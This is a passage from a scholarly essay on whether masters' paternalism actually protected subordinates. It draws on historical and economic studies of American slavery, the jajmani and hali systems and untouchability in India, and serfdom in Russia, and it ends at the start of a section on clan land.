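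The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman used Barrow's record of 160 whippings over two years in *Time on the Cross* (1974) to argue that most planters relied less on the whip than people supposed. They took the number of slaves, about 200, from an inventory made after Barrow's death in 1854, and estimated that 120 of them were workers. That gives 0.7 whippings per worker per year. They added that about half the workers were never whipped in those two years.

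The historian Herbert Gutman attacked this average in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (1975). The 1840 census recorded only 129 slaves at Highland, according to a page from San José State University. If the same proportion of them worked, there were about 77 workers, and the average rises to 1.03 whippings a year. But Gutman objected mainly to using an average per person. He asked instead how often somebody on the plantation was whipped.

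| Question about Highland in 1840–41 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whippings per worker a year, with 120 workers | 0.7 |
| Whippings per worker a year, with about 77 workers | 1.03 |
| Time between whippings of any slave | 4.56 days |
| Time between whippings of a man | 7.3 days |
| Time between whippings of a woman | 12.2 days |
| Field workers whipped at least once | 60 of 77 |

Asking how often workers knew of a whipping, rather than how often each was whipped, matters more than correcting the census. On the corrected figures, an average worker could still go nearly a year between whippings, but he would know of about eighty a year, often of people he had grown up with. Gutman made the same point with lynching. In the 1890s, mobs lynched about 127 Black people a year, or one every three days. An individual's chance of being lynched in a given year was about 0.00002, but that small fraction does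 not show that lynching had little effect on how Black southerners lived.

Gutman's measure is better for judging whether Barrow was a paternalist. Owners punished people in public to frighten everyone else, and the number of blows each person received doesn't capture that fear. The strongest evidence against the mild reading is that Barrow whipped nearly four in five of his field workers, not just a few troublemakers. It is unclear whether he was typical, since few owners counted their whippings so carefully.

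San José State's extracts from Barrow's diary record presents to his slaves as well as punishments. At Christmas in 1840 he handed out $700, about $5.40 each if he divided it among all 129. A few days into January he gave them "a verry fine dinner", inspected their manners in the ballroom, and jailed several for rudeness. The year before, he had planned to exhibit a recaptured runaway named Dennis in a red flannel cap, on a scaffold in the middle of the slave quarter.

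The gifts shrank when money was short. In 1842 Barrow provided food and drink but wrote that times were too hard for anything more, and he recorded no celebration in 1843 or 1844. By Christmas 1845 he was complaining that his slaves "want too much". The complaint slightly supports Genovese, since the slaves evidently expected something from Barrow, but their expectation did not oblige him to give it.

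### The trade in families

Barrow could spare a little money at Christmas without changing how he farmed, but keeping families together could mean refusing a large sum. As cotton spread west, planters in Louisiana and Mississippi paid more for young workers than planters in Virginia or Maryland did, and professional traders bought slaves in the older states to sell in the new ones. Baptist's *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor* begins with Charles Ball, an enslaved man in Maryland with a wife and children, whom a trader bought in 1805 and marched south in chains.

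In *Speculators and Slaves* (1989), Michael Tadman estimated how many people shared Ball's experience. He followed age groups through successive censuses. If a state had far fewer slaves aged 20 to 29 than expected from the number aged 10 to 19 a decade before and normal deaths, the missing people had presumably left. He then distinguished slaves who had moved with their owners from those taken by traders. Planters who moved west took old people and babies with them, whereas traders mostly wanted people between their early teens and mid-twenties, so an outflow heavy with young adults points to the trade. Tadman concluded that sales accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the movement, far more than the 16 per cent Fogel and Engerman had estimated.

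Tadman estimated that the interstate slave trade broke about one in five first marriages in the exporting states, and that local sales and other actions by owners raised this to about one in three. The trade also took about one in three children under fourteen from one or both parents. These figures depend on assumptions about when slaves married and whom traders chose, so they could be far off. But Fogel and Engerman's low figure for broken marriages came from New Orleans sale records, which might not mention that a woman who arrived alone had left a husband in Virginia.

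Some owners sold slaves because of debt or a death in the family, but Tadman argued from traders' papers that most sellers did not have to sell and did so because the price was good. According to Fredrickson, Tadman thought this showed that paternalism was little more than propaganda and self-delusion. Owners who never sold anyone could still break up a family by moving west, because many slaves had a husband or wife on a neighbouring farm.

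Charles Colcock Jones tried to do better when he became directly involved in selling more than 200 slaves after an uncle's death. Hahn reports that he kept parents and children together, which probably cost the estate money, because family groups in the New Orleans market sold for much less than their members would have brought separately. But the rule was narrow, and Hahn quotes a letter in which a slave named Abram told his wife, Dinah, that he had been sold and asked her to say goodbye to his parents for him. Jones later punished a woman he considered troublesome by selling her with her whole family, so they all lost everyone else they knew.

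### Cotton, seeds and account books

Family feeling also competed with profit on the cotton frontier, where owners were getting more and more cotton from each worker. In 2008 the economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode published picking records from 142 plantations, showing that the average amount of cotton a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. Historians still disagree about the cause, and the answer affects how much profit a humane master would have had to give up.

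Edward Baptist, in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), attributed the rise in cotton picked per person to torture. He wrote that overseers weighed each person's cotton every evening, whipped those who fell short of an individual target, and raised the targets over time. Reformers, many of them evangelicals, told masters that kindness and profit went together. Porter (2016) argues in *Profits Versus Paternalism* that if whipping brought in far more cotton, this was false, and only the most benevolent owners would have given up the extra profit. She adds that many slaveholders were in debt and so badly placed to make such a sacrifice.

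Olmstead and Rhode think that better seeds were the main cause. Breeders developed new varieties, some with Mexican ancestry, whose larger bolls opened wider and were easier to pluck. This explanation seems stronger for the long rise in picking rates. Overseers already had whips in 1801, so violence could explain a fourfold increase only if they had become much harsher, or much better at using it, over sixty years. Nobody has measured such a change. Fogel and Engerman had attributed the productivity of large plantations to the discipline of gang labour combined with rewards, but the uneven gifts in Barrow's diary give little support to the part about rewards.

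The seed explanation doesn't imply that cotton planters were any gentler, however. By the logic of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a plant that let a woman pick 150 pounds a day instead of 50 also gave her owner more reason to whip her for stopping at 120. Seeds could have caused most of the increase while whipping forced slaves to work as fast as the new plants allowed. If so, Porter's argument holds in a weaker form, in which kindness cost planters some money but perhaps not a great deal.

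Planters kept careful track of their slaves' output and value. Caitlin Rosenthal's *Accounting for Slavery* (2018) describes the printed account books that Thomas Affleck, a Mississippi planter, sold from the late 1840s. They had a space for the cotton each slave picked each day, and forms on which the owner entered every slave's value at the beginning and end of the year. A planter could therefore record a boy's growth as a capital gain. He may still have been fond of the boy, as farmers can be fond of animals they raise for sale, but he had a price in front of him when he decided whether to keep the boy's family together.

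### Constraint, self-deception or cover

Genovese thought that paternalism limited what masters could do, however much they broke its rules. In *Fatal Self-Deception* (2011), he and his wife, the historian Elizabeth Fox-Genovese, put more weight on masters' illusions, arguing that slaveholders sincerely believed in their own benevolence and in their slaves' loyalty, but were badly wrong about the loyalty. Jones is a good example. As a young man he agonised over slavery, and in 1829 his wife, Mary, called it one of the greatest curses a people could have, though she thought slaves were not fit for freedom. During the Civil War, some of the slaves the family trusted most helped bring slavery down. Hahn writes that Jones regarded those who fled to the Union army as traitors, and that in 1863 more than seventy others were loaded into boxcars and sent inland.

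A man who had only pretended to believe in his slaves' loyalty would have had less reason to be shocked, though he might still have been angry about his losses. Jones's belief evidently had limits, since he did not rely on it once the Union army came near.

Johnson is much less willing to credit masters with good faith, and concludes that "the slaveholders were liars". He notes that their paternalist statements mostly appear in letters to other whites, where they mourn slaves who have died, complain about slaves who have run off, or boast of managing people without the whip. One slaveholder explained in 1838 that he did this by telling his slaves he would sell them if they misbehaved. In an interview that Fredrickson cites, the former slave Sam Kilgore remembered a master who also never whipped anyone and threatened to sell them instead.

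The threat of sale also let masters exploit the family ties they claimed to respect. A young man with no relatives nearby might not much mind being sold, but a father of four would do a great deal to avoid it. An owner who encouraged marriage could therefore be kind and increase his own power at the same time. The threat worked only because traders did take people away, and Tadman's figures show how believable it was.

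Calling these slaveholders liars still seems too simple. In Fredrickson's account of a different book by Johnson, *Soul by Soul* (1999), buyers in the New Orleans slave market told themselves that they were rescuing the people they bought. One planter wrote that prices were too high but that he might buy some relatives of slaves he already owned, and he mentioned in the same sentence that he had an empty plantation where he could use them. He may well have believed both reasons, which was easy because both favored buying. We cannot tell from his letter what he would have done if they had conflicted.

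Former slaves' memories don't settle how many masters were sincere about paternalism. Some people interviewed in the 1930s spoke warmly of their owners. But most had been children when slavery ended, and many were talking to white southerners at the height of segregation, so they had reason to be polite. Even so, accounts of whipping recur throughout the interviews. Henrietta King remembered that when she was eight or nine, her mistress pinned her head under a rocking chair and beat her for about an hour over a piece of candy, disfiguring her face for life. Fredrickson thinks nobody can say what proportion of masters were real paternalists, and the surviving evidence can't prove him wrong.

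### What masters would pay for

The clearest case of a protection that lasted even though masters stood to gain from breaking it comes from the coast of South Carolina and Georgia. Slaves there worked by the task, a fixed amount of hoeing or ditching for the day, and kept whatever time was left. The northern journalist Frederick Law Olmsted, who travelled through the region in the 1850s, wrote that custom had settled the size of most tasks and that masters found it hard to increase them. A master who raised them very much risked "a general stampede to the 'swamp'", with his slaves running away. Masters mostly kept to the customary tasks. This is what Genovese described, but the risk of slaves running away kept the custom in place at least as much as masters' conscience did.

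Many slaves used their spare time to raise crops and poultry. Hill's *Slave Economies and the Paternalist Ideal in Antebellum South Carolina* uses plantation account books to study how slaves traded with their owners between the 1830s and the late 1850s. It argues that both the slaves' interest in trade and the owners' ideas of mastery helped this trade grow. The trade probably cost owners little. They got eggs and corn, and slaves who could sell chickens to them had less reason to sell the chickens, or the owners' cotton, to strangers at night.

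Masters sometimes gave care that brought them nothing. Frederick Douglass wrote in 1845 that his grandmother's owners had left her to live alone in a hut once she was too old to work, and in 1848 he blamed his former master, Thomas Auld. A year later he publicly withdrew the charge against Auld, having heard that Auld had taken her in and was looking after her, though she could no longer do profitable work. The correction is believable because Douglass had good reason to think badly of Auld.

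Tadman later suggested that this sort of care probably went to a few "key slaves", such as a driver, a nurse or a cook, with whom many masters had close relations. He thought these masters based their good opinion of themselves on how they treated key slaves, and so could sell field hands they barely knew without feeling that they had betrayed anyone. This would explain why masters' letters could be full of affection in the same decades that the trade was breaking one marriage in five. The pattern resembles that of Tocqueville's noblewoman, who was kind to her own servants.

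Other masters put little pressure on an owner who fell short of the paternalist ideal. Southern preachers condemned cruelty and the separation of families, but Porter read thousands of disciplinary cases from their churches and found only one for abusing a slave. The church acquitted the accused man with a word of admonishment.

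## Patronage and untouchability in Indian villages

Custom limited slaves' daily work on the South Carolina coast. In many Indian villages, it also determined which families would shave a landowner and mend his plough, and roughly how much of his harvest they could expect in return. These landowners were at least as sure of their rank as American planters.

A caste is a hereditary group whose members marry one another and hold a place in a local ranking. *Caste in Stone* (Hoff and Pandey 2026) reports that an average village has about twelve castes and that 95 per cent of marriages are still between members of the same caste. Below the ranked castes were people called untouchable because others believed their touch was polluting. Higher castes barred them from temples, shared wells and most schools, and made them live at the edge of the village. Many of their descendants call themselves Dalits,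 "the oppressed". B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into an untouchable caste, described Hindu society as "a multi-storied tower with no staircase and no entrance", meaning that people could not leave the caste they were born into.

In Hindu belief, high and low could change places in the next life. The Chandogya Upanishad, an early scripture, warns that people who behave badly may be reborn as a dog, a pig or an outcaste. A Brahman, a member of the highest-ranking group, therefore had some reason to fear becoming an untouchable. But according to the law books, he would earn a good rebirth by keeping the rules of his caste, which included avoiding untouchables. He could also conclude that the untouchables around him were being punished for crimes in their own earlier lives. Fear of a low rebirth thus encouraged him to keep the rules strictly and gave him hardly any reason to soften them.

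Hoff and Pandey describe origin stories that some formerly untouchable castes tell to explain their position, in which the caste once ranked high and fell through a terrible accident or a trick. The castes that tell these stories claim a better place in the ranking without rejecting the ranking itself.

### Shares of the grain heap

In 1936 William Wiser, an American missionary, described the jajmani system, which he named after *jajman*, the word for a patron. Mayer (2023), in *The Jajmani System*, defines it as hereditary ties between landowning families and families of other castes who serve them throughout the year. A carpenter repaired his patrons' ploughs and a barber shaved them, and at harvest each collected a customary share of the grain. Their sons inherited both the trade and the patrons.

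Wiser thought this gave everyone in the village security. The anthropologist Oscar Lewis (1958), in *Village Life in Northern India*, disagreed after studying a village near Delhi. One caste, the Jats, owned all the village land, including the ground under everyone else's houses. They could evict anyone who displeased them, and used this power to exact unpaid labour. Beidelman (1959), in *A comparative analysis of the jajmani system*, also considered the system exploitative, because patrons controlled the land and their clients had little besides their services.

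Wiser and his critics may both have been right. A barber could value the grain he received and still be unable to refuse a day's unpaid work. The threat of eviction was one of the patron's means of coercion, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call "guns".

The anthropologist C. J. Fuller doubted that the jajmani system existed and, according to *Reconceiving the Grain Heap*, called it an "anthropological fiction". His 1989 essay, *Misconceiving the grain heap*, criticises the idea of an ancient village economy that worked by custom and without money, symbolised by the grain heap on the threshing floor. Scholars had assumed that markets were new to the villages, whether they saw the system as mutual support or as exploitation, and Fuller used historical records to challenge this assumption. Mayer (2008), in *Inventing Village Tradition*, traces the north Indian version back only to the late nineteenth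 century.

Fuller's criticism doesn't change the fact that families received grain, but it weakens any claim that markets destroyed an age-old duty. If Mayer's date is right, patrons in north India took on these duties when trade was already well established.

Many of the poorest people got no share of the harvest. *The jajmani system*, a field study of the village of Mayasandra, reports that labourers did not receive the harvest payments its author had expected. Only the smaller farmers and those in outlying hamlets made such payments, and they paid barbers, washermen and blacksmiths. The study adds that most descriptions of the system, including Wiser's, mention only such service castes. Some untouchable families, such as leather-workers, did receive shares in other villages, so untouchability alone did not exclude people. The difficulty of replacing a worker may explain the pattern better.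 A village with one blacksmith had to keep him, but it usually had more field hands than it needed.

### The halis of south Gujarat

In south Gujarat, on India's west coast, some field labourers did have patrons. The Dutch sociologist Jan Breman began fieldwork there in 1961 and described their bondage, called halipratha, in a 1974 book. The masters were Anavil Brahmans, and the labourers were Dublas, a tribal community rather than an untouchable caste.

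According to an essay in New Left Review, bondage usually began when a young Dubla borrowed the cost of his marriage from a landowner and became his hali, or farm servant. He worked in the master's fields and his wife in the master's house. The master gave them grain, even in the months when there was little work. They never paid off the loan, and neither side really expected them to, since the debt assured the master of labour and the family of food.

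A hali could also get a place for his hut on the master's land and a small plot for growing grain. The extras described in Breman's *Capitalism, Inequality and Labour in India* (2019) include clothes at the change of season and a meal, tea or tobacco on busy days. Masters gave or withheld these extras as they pleased. According to The Wire, halis also received some rations when they were too ill or old to work.

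The masters wanted more than labour from this arrangement. Breman argues that having many dependants gave a landowner political power and standing and freed his family from ploughing, which Brahmans considered polluting. Breman (2023), in *The relationship between the Anavils and Dublas of South Gujarat*, reports that poorer Anavils still worked their own land until late in the colonial period, and that the caste's claim to high rank depended on having Dublas to do such work. He suspects that both groups came from the same local population. In one version of the Anavils' own origin myth, a god raises some of the hill tribes above their neighbours.

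If Breman is right, the Anavils needed inferiors to have superior status, which gave them a reason to attract and keep dependants even when extra workers added little to the harvest. This did not keep individual halis safe. In the mid-1920s two of Gandhi's followers met a Dubla woman whose husband had run away from a master who ill-treated him. The master had traced him and brought him back.

British officials at first described halipratha as a form of slavery but did little about it. After an act of 1843 ended legal recognition of slavery in India, they treated the hali as a free man who had agreed to work off a loan. Nath, in *Neo-Bondage and Unfree Labour in Rural Gujarat*, explains that this view protected the master's rights as a creditor. Officials expected bondage to eventually give way to free labour, according to Radical Notes' *A Review of Labour Bondage in West India* (2007).

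A government enquiry into 800 villages across India in 1950–51 found that permanent labourers earned at least 30 per cent less a day than casual labourers. They usually got more days of work, however, so accepting the lower wage might have been sensible. A Gandhian social worker wrote in 1946 that Dublas considered it an honour to have a master, and a government committee said two years later that many halis dreaded the abolition of the system. Breman disputes the conclusion that they were content. They had no land of their own, and their alternative was hunger in the slack season.

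He also warns against stories of kind masters and loyal servants in the old days. Landlords told these stories, and colonial officials wrote them down. He writes that the halis "had neither voice nor visibility".

### Why the care stopped

From the late nineteenth century, landowners in south Gujarat increasingly grew crops such as cotton for sale and hired more casual labourers, whom they could dismiss when the work ran out. Larger landowners kept some permanent servants, but Breman found that they now made these servants work longer days and seldom gave them plots, clothes or further loans. Masters also became less willing to care for servants who were ill or old, and Breman describes what was left as "naked exploitation".

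The halis lost many of their old favours, and political reform did not bring them the wages or hours it promised. In January 1939, with Gandhi present, landowners agreed to a settlement that would free halis from debt after twelve years' service, limit the working day to eight hours in normal seasons and pay men four and a half annas a day, a little over a quarter of a rupee. In exchange, the landowners would stop providing meals and other perquisites. They did not honour the settlement. A second agreement in 1948 declared the system abolished, but three years later a committee of the ruling Congress Party found that bondage continued.

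The change could mean that a norm broke down or that the masters stopped needing clients. Security of rank cannot explain it, because the Anavils' rank was as secure in 1960 as in 1860. A lack of money cannot explain it either, at least for the larger landowners, since some of them were growing richer. They still employed servants and could have kept feeding the old ones if they had felt obliged to. That they didn't suggests that much of the earlier care had depended on what a retinue did for a master's standing. Nath notes that rich villagers were spending more on conspicuous consumption in the same period. A man who could impress his neighbours with a new house had less need of a large group of servants. Adam Smith described a similar change among European barons, who gave up their retainers to buy luxuries, and the obligations of Scottish clan chiefs ended in much the same way.

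A norm of good treatment may still have existed while the arrangement lasted. Halis called a good master *dhaniamo*, a title of honour for a landlord who saw to his servants' well-being, so there was evidently a standard for masters. But if esteem enforced that standard, it would last only while neighbours admired men for meeting it.

Halis also helped to end the relationship. After independence in 1947, they increasingly left one master for another without paying their debts, or chose irregular day labour over a secure but demeaning place in a master's yard. Brahmans then turned to mango orchards, where one servant could do the work all year. The village now had too many labourers, and landowners no longer had to compete for them. Halis even lost the customary right to glean from the master's fields.

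How much treatment worsened is uncertain, because much of the evidence for the earlier period comes from the landlords' stories. If masters had always neglected sick servants more often than they admitted, the decline was smaller than it looks. Breman still thinks the change was real, and he saw its later stages himself.

Debt bondage has since returned in a form that Breman calls neo-bondage, which involves almost no patronage. A recruiter, known as a jobber, gives a labourer an advance in the slack season, and the labourer must then leave home to work it off in a brick kiln or a sugar-cane field. Employers often hold back most of his pay until the season ends to stop him from leaving for a better job, and after that they owe him no food or shelter. Nath cites Breman's estimate that about 15 per cent of India's workers cannot choose when, where, for whom and for what pay they work.

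### Surveys of untouchability

Dublas had at least lived beside their masters and worked in their houses. Most villages still keep Dalits at a distance. Hoff and Pandey cite a four-year study of 1,589 villages in Gujarat, published in 2010. In more than 97 per cent of them, Dalits could not touch other people's water pots or utensils, or rent a house outside the Dalit quarter.

An earlier study by Ghanshyam Shah and colleagues, *Untouchability in Rural India* (2006), covered 565 villages in eleven states. In almost half of the villages, other castes kept Dalits away from water sources. In more than a quarter, Dalits could not enter the police station, which must have made it hard for them to report a crime.

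The main national figures come from the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12. Interviewers asked whether anyone in the household practised untouchability. If the answer was no, they asked whether a Dalit could enter the kitchen or use the cooking utensils. The *Indian Express* reported in 2014 that 27 per cent of households had admitted to untouchability in some form. The share ranged from 1 per cent in West Bengal to 53 per cent in Madhya Pradesh.

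The newspaper's figure for Brahmin households was 52 per cent, while Hoff and Pandey give 43 per cent. The newspaper may have counted answers to both questions, and Hoff and Pandey only answers to the first. Both figures are probably too low, because the constitution has banned untouchability since 1950 and some people will have been unwilling to admit to practising it. The survey is also about fifteen years old.

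The rates for villages and for households differ so much partly because they measure different things. A village still practises untouchability if only a quarter of its households keep Dalits out of their kitchens, and a Dalit who lives there has to know which households those are. Gutman's objection to averaging Barrow's whippings applies here too.

Untouchability could cost the higher castes money. Siwan Anderson studied 120 villages in north India in 1997–98. Hoff and Pandey report her finding that low-caste farmers' yields were 45 per cent higher where low-caste people owned the irrigation water than where high-caste people did. This was probably because high-caste owners were reluctant to share water with them, even though irrigation would have increased the crop by enough for both sides to gain from a sale. Secure elites can evidently keep to a shared norm that loses them money, but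 this one harmed the people below them.

In 2020, 40 per cent of low-caste children under five were stunted, meaning much too short for their age, compared with 27 per cent of high-caste children. Most of the gap reflects differences in factors such as mothers' health and schooling and neighbourhood sanitation. When these factors were similar, low-caste children were still 5 percentage points more likely to be stunted. Hoff and Pandey attribute this partly to discrimination in access to water, health care and food from the government.

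Higher castes can also withdraw what little a Dalit gets from them. In a social boycott, a whole village refuses to employ a person, sell him provisions or let him have water. Violent crimes against Dalits also tend to rise as their living standards catch up with those of higher castes.

### Ambedkar on fellow-feeling

Ambedkar thought caste itself made people indifferent to the suffering of others. He argued this in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), a speech he wrote for Hindu reformers in Lahore and published himself after they saw the text and withdrew their invitation. He wrote that a Hindu felt responsible only for his own caste. Hindus had "sympathy, but not for men of other castes," he wrote, and they gave to charity mostly within their caste.

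This resembles Tocqueville's argument about inherited rank, but Tocqueville was thinking of a few broad classes, while Ambedkar was describing thousands of groups ranked in what he called an "ascending scale of reverence and a descending scale of contempt". Almost every caste could look down on another, so even a caste near the bottom had something to lose if the ranking disappeared. This made it less likely to join those below it against those at the top.

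Gandhi hoped to end untouchability without ending caste. He called hereditary occupation an eternal principle and thought people could keep their inherited places without despising one another. Ambedkar believed contempt would last as long as caste did.

The survey figures for West Bengal give Gandhi some support. Almost nobody there admitted to practising untouchability, though a study of newspaper marriage advertisements in the state found that even highly educated families strongly preferred a match within their caste. It seems people can give up the most humiliating rules while caste survives. But Ambedkar's argument was about caring what happens to someone, which is much more than letting him use a cup.

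### Who punishes a wrong

In *Caste and Punishment* (2009; final version 2011), Hoff, Kshetramade and Fehr tested whether men would pay to punish someone who had cheated a member of their own caste. More than 200 groups of three men took part, from over 100 villages in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh. The men came from two high castes, Brahmins and Thakurs, and two low ones, Chamars and Pasis.

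The first player had 50 rupees, which he could keep or send to the second. If he sent the money, the experimenters tripled it. The second player, who also started with 50, then had 200 rupees and could either return 100 or keep everything. The third player started with 100 rupees and could spend them to punish the second, who lost ten rupees for every two spent. A hundred rupees was nearly two days' wages for an unskilled farm worker. The players never met, and learned one another's caste only from surnames that the experimenters had made up.

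High and low castes had the same standard of honesty, and more than 80 per cent of each returned the money. Most also expected cheats to be punished, but this happened much more often when the third player was of high caste. When the third player shared the victim's caste, high-caste men punished a man who kept the money by an average of 8.8 rupees more than one who returned it, compared with 4.6 rupees more for low-caste men. Wealth and education did not explain the gap.

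High-caste men were more willing than low-caste men to punish a wrong only when the victim belonged to their own caste. A Thakur was no readier than a Pasi to punish a wrong done to a stranger from another caste. The comparisons that Hoff and Pandey describe do not settle whether a Brahmin would pay to punish someone who had wronged a Chamar, which would be the most direct test of whether high castes protected low ones.

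Hoff and her colleagues suggest that the low castes' weaker response makes it harder for them to act together. This weakens their leverage, since a landlord has less to fear from cheating one labourer if the others let it pass. Hoff and Pandey think high castes helped cause this weakness, because they long forbade low castes to hold large weddings or festivals, where people might have come to feel like a community. The experiment cannot confirm this. Low-caste men may also have learned from experience that punishing anyone brings trouble, though that would not explain why they held back only when the victim was one of their own.

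Low-caste men were able to cooperate. In another experiment in the same region, pairs of men repeatedly chose between a safe option and one that paid more, but only if both chose it. A man who chose it alone lost half his stake. By the final round, 73 per cent of low-caste pairs had settled on the higher-paying option, compared with 32 per cent of high-caste pairs. High-caste men were much quicker to give up after a loss, and Hoff and Pandey think they took the loss as an insult.

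High-caste men also seemed to care more about having more than others. In a different study, men divided money between themselves and another person. High-caste men typically gave up some income to get a larger share than the other person, while low-caste men generally did not. This looks like the desire to have people beneath oneself, which Smith thought kept slavery going.

Another experiment concerns how far dependants in a patronage relationship trust whoever decides what they get. In 2004 Hoff and Pandey offered boys in Uttar Pradesh a choice between a sure payment and a larger one for solving a puzzle. When boys who solved it were paid automatically, low-caste boys were no more likely than high-caste boys to refuse the puzzle. When an adult had some discretion in judging success, 67 per cent of low-caste boys refused, compared with 30 per cent of high-caste boys. This difference appeared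 only when the experimenters had announced each boy's caste and all the boys in the session had the same caste status.

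## Lords' customary duties to serfs, clansmen and tenants

In south Gujarat, masters stopped caring for old servants once a large retinue no longer gave them standing. Many European lords were supposed to help their people whether or not they gained from it. This duty came with their rank, and a lord who let his people starve lost honour.

Honour protects tenants only if the lord cares about the opinion of people who can see how he treats them. If his friends in the capital judge him by his carriage and his dinners, hunger on his estate doesn't lower their opinion of him, while any rent he forgives leaves him less to spend on impressing them. The duty is also easy to shrink, because people who agree that a lord owes help in a bad year may still disagree about whether he owes a gift or a loan.

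### Famine law on Russian estates

In Russia, a decree of 1734 required nobles to look after their serfs during famines. Bartlett (2003) notes in *Serfdom and State Power in Imperial Russia* that owners faced few other legal restrictions. By the mid-eighteenth century a noble could buy, sell and bequeath his serfs like any other property, though he could not lawfully kill them.

The tsar originally expected nobles to serve him as soldiers and officials in return for their power over serfs. In 1762 the crown released nobles from compulsory service, but it kept the serfs bound until 1861. Between those dates, a noble could live off his serfs without serving the state.

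In April 1797 Emperor Paul I forbade landlords to make serfs work on Sundays, and declared that the other six days should be split equally between the lord's work and the serfs' own. The wording did not make clear whether the three-day limit was an order or advice, and officials rarely enforced it. In parts of Ukraine, where two days had been usual, a lord could read it as permission to demand a third day. Bartlett reports that Paul thought peasants were better looked after by private owners than they would be if free.

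The famine law had more effect, at least on the estates of the richest nobles. Broadstreet's *Serfdom, the State, and the Problem of Enforcement* uses their archives to show that landlords set up granaries, made every serf farm his allotment and contribute grain each year, and imposed steep fines on those who didn't. One estate fined a serf named Ivan Titov three silver roubles in June 1831 for leaving his fields fallow. The state also threatened to fine landlords whose serfs went begging, so landlords ordered the village communes to support the destitute out of communal funds. Clerks sometimes noted that the commune had obeyed.

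These lords met their obligations mostly with their serfs' grain and money. A granary filled by serfs can still save lives, and a lord who forced his villages to store grain in good years may have done them a real service. But he gave up very little himself, so the granaries are weak evidence that he felt bound to make sacrifices for his serfs.

The communes were reluctant to pay for relief. Dennison, in *Poor relief in rural Russia* (2005), studied petitions from Voshchazhnikovo, the Yaroslavl estate of the Sheremetyevs, one of the richest families in Russia. She found no formal system of relief, and the commune turned down most requests, even for temporary help. It gave land only to households that could pay the dues and taxes that came with it, because all the peasants were jointly responsible for those payments. The poorest got no land and had to depend on relatives or work for richer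 serfs, often for life. Historians had often assumed instead that communes shared out land according to need.

Richer serfs at Voshchazhnikovo did much better. Dennison's thesis, *Economy and society in rural Russia*, describes serfs who sold, mortgaged and bequeathed private land, and others who worked in Moscow and St Petersburg. The law did not let them own land in their own names, so the landlord let them buy it in his. This was a valuable protection, but only as long as he chose to honour it. In one case, he put good relations with another noble ahead of his duty to protect a serf. The serf had asked him to intervene against a competitor from a neighbouring estate. According to Broadstreet, he replied that he sympathised, but that stepping in would provoke a conflict with the other landlord and bring everyone "great unpleasantness".

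### Food and flogging at Petrovskoe

The American historian Steven Hoch described a more closely supervised estate in *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986). Petrovskoe, in the black-earth province of Tambov, belonged to the Gagarin family, and its serfs worked the family's fields instead of paying rent. Hoch found that the serfs were knowledgeable farmers who mostly had enough to eat, including regular meat. They built up herds in good years and lost them when the harvest failed. The bailiff had reason to keep every household able to work, because a family without a horse could not plough for the Gagarins.

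The Petrovskoe estate kept its serfs decently fed but still had most of the men beaten. Living conditions were dirty, and close to half of the children died very young. Hoch found that over two years in the late 1820s, the estate flogged 79 per cent of its adult male workers at least once and 24 per cent more than once. Bennet Barrow whipped almost the same share of his field workers in Louisiana, though the comparison is rough because his group included women and beatings could vary enormously in severity.

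The usual offence was stealing wood or grain. Serfs thought it wrong to steal from each other, but they regarded the Gagarins' wood and grain as their own. The family evidently disagreed, and its bailiff could punish serfs with birch rods.

Hoch argued that serfs suffered more from other serfs than from the landlord. Household heads, usually men over forty, ran the commune. They arranged their children's marriages and chose which young men went to the army. They cooperated with the bailiff because he backed their authority. This arrangement might suggest that the Gagarins were not to blame for much of the oppression, but they depended on it for their labour and could have stopped supporting it. (Great Russian lords often left daily life to the village, as Kolchin's comparison with the American South showed.)

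Petrovskoe was probably better managed than most estates, because badly managed ones seldom left such full records. Heights are better evidence of how the wider population lived. In *Russian living standards under the Tsars* (2008), Boris Mironov and Brian A'Hearn found that heights in the province of Saratov fell in the late eighteenth century, and blamed rising taxes and dues. A scholar cited by Bartlett, by contrast, thought that Russian peasants of the 1780s lived in "rude abundance". The famine law, already decades old by then, required lords to feed serfs when the harvest failed but did not limit how much lords took in ordinary years.

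### What changed when the serfs were freed

Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) found in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* that serfs gained from being freed. This suggests that lords had not been giving them a great deal of protection, since losing it should have left them worse off in some way.

The study covers 46 provinces of European Russia. In 1858 serfs made up from 0.1 per cent of the rural population in Arkhangelsk to 83 per cent in Mogilev. Markevich and Zhuravskaya compared how much provinces with many serfs and provinces with few changed after 1861, allowing each province its own long-term trend. Provinces with many serfs might still have differed in some other way that began to matter around 1861. To deal with this, they used the state's confiscation of monastery lands in 1764. The state was less likely to give these lands to nobles afterwards, so provinces with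 many former monastery serfs had fewer private serfs a century later, for reasons that had little to do with the economy of the 1860s.

In Markevich and Zhuravskaya's 2017 draft, the abolition of serfdom raised the amount of grain harvested per seed sown by 16.5 per cent in an average province, equal to about 39 years of normal progress. *This land is my land* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, gives a gain of 19.2 per cent for a move from the third of provinces with the fewest serfs to the third with the most. Abolition also added an estimated 17.7 per cent to Russia's national income in the second half of the nineteenth century.

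The army measured conscripts' heights at about age 21, which allows a comparison of men born before and after emancipation. Men born to former serfs after emancipation were 0.78 centimetres taller than they would have been under serfdom. The 2017 draft put the gain at 1.35 centimetres, so the exact figure depends on the method. Even the smaller figure probably understates the benefit, because a boy born in 1859 counted as born under serfdom although he was free from the age of two.

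A difference of less than a centimetre suggests that lords had been taking more from serf families than they gave back in relief. It is too small to indicate a change from starvation to plenty, and it is compatible with the well-fed households Hoch describes.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya think that harvests improved mainly because what economists call the ratchet effect ended. In an invented example, a family grows 20 sacks of grain, owes its lord 8, and could grow 25 by working much harder. If the lord then raised its dues to 12, the family would keep 13 sacks instead of 12, which would hardly be worth the effort. If he left them at 8, it would keep 17. Serfs who expected their lord to raise the dues therefore had good reason to work slowly and hide what they grew. That reason disappeared after 1861, because lords could no longer raise the dues.

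Some lords had kept dues steady by custom. In their 2017 draft, Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that emancipation raised harvests in provinces where lords had been unable to convince serfs that dues would stay the same, but had no measurable effect on productivity where lords had succeeded. Customary limits on dues therefore seem to have worked about as well as legal ones, but only in a minority of provinces. However, the researchers inferred the strength of custom from how many former serfs agreed to the charters that fixed their dues after 1861, and peasants could have agreed for other reasons, such as better terms.

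### Clan land and fighting men

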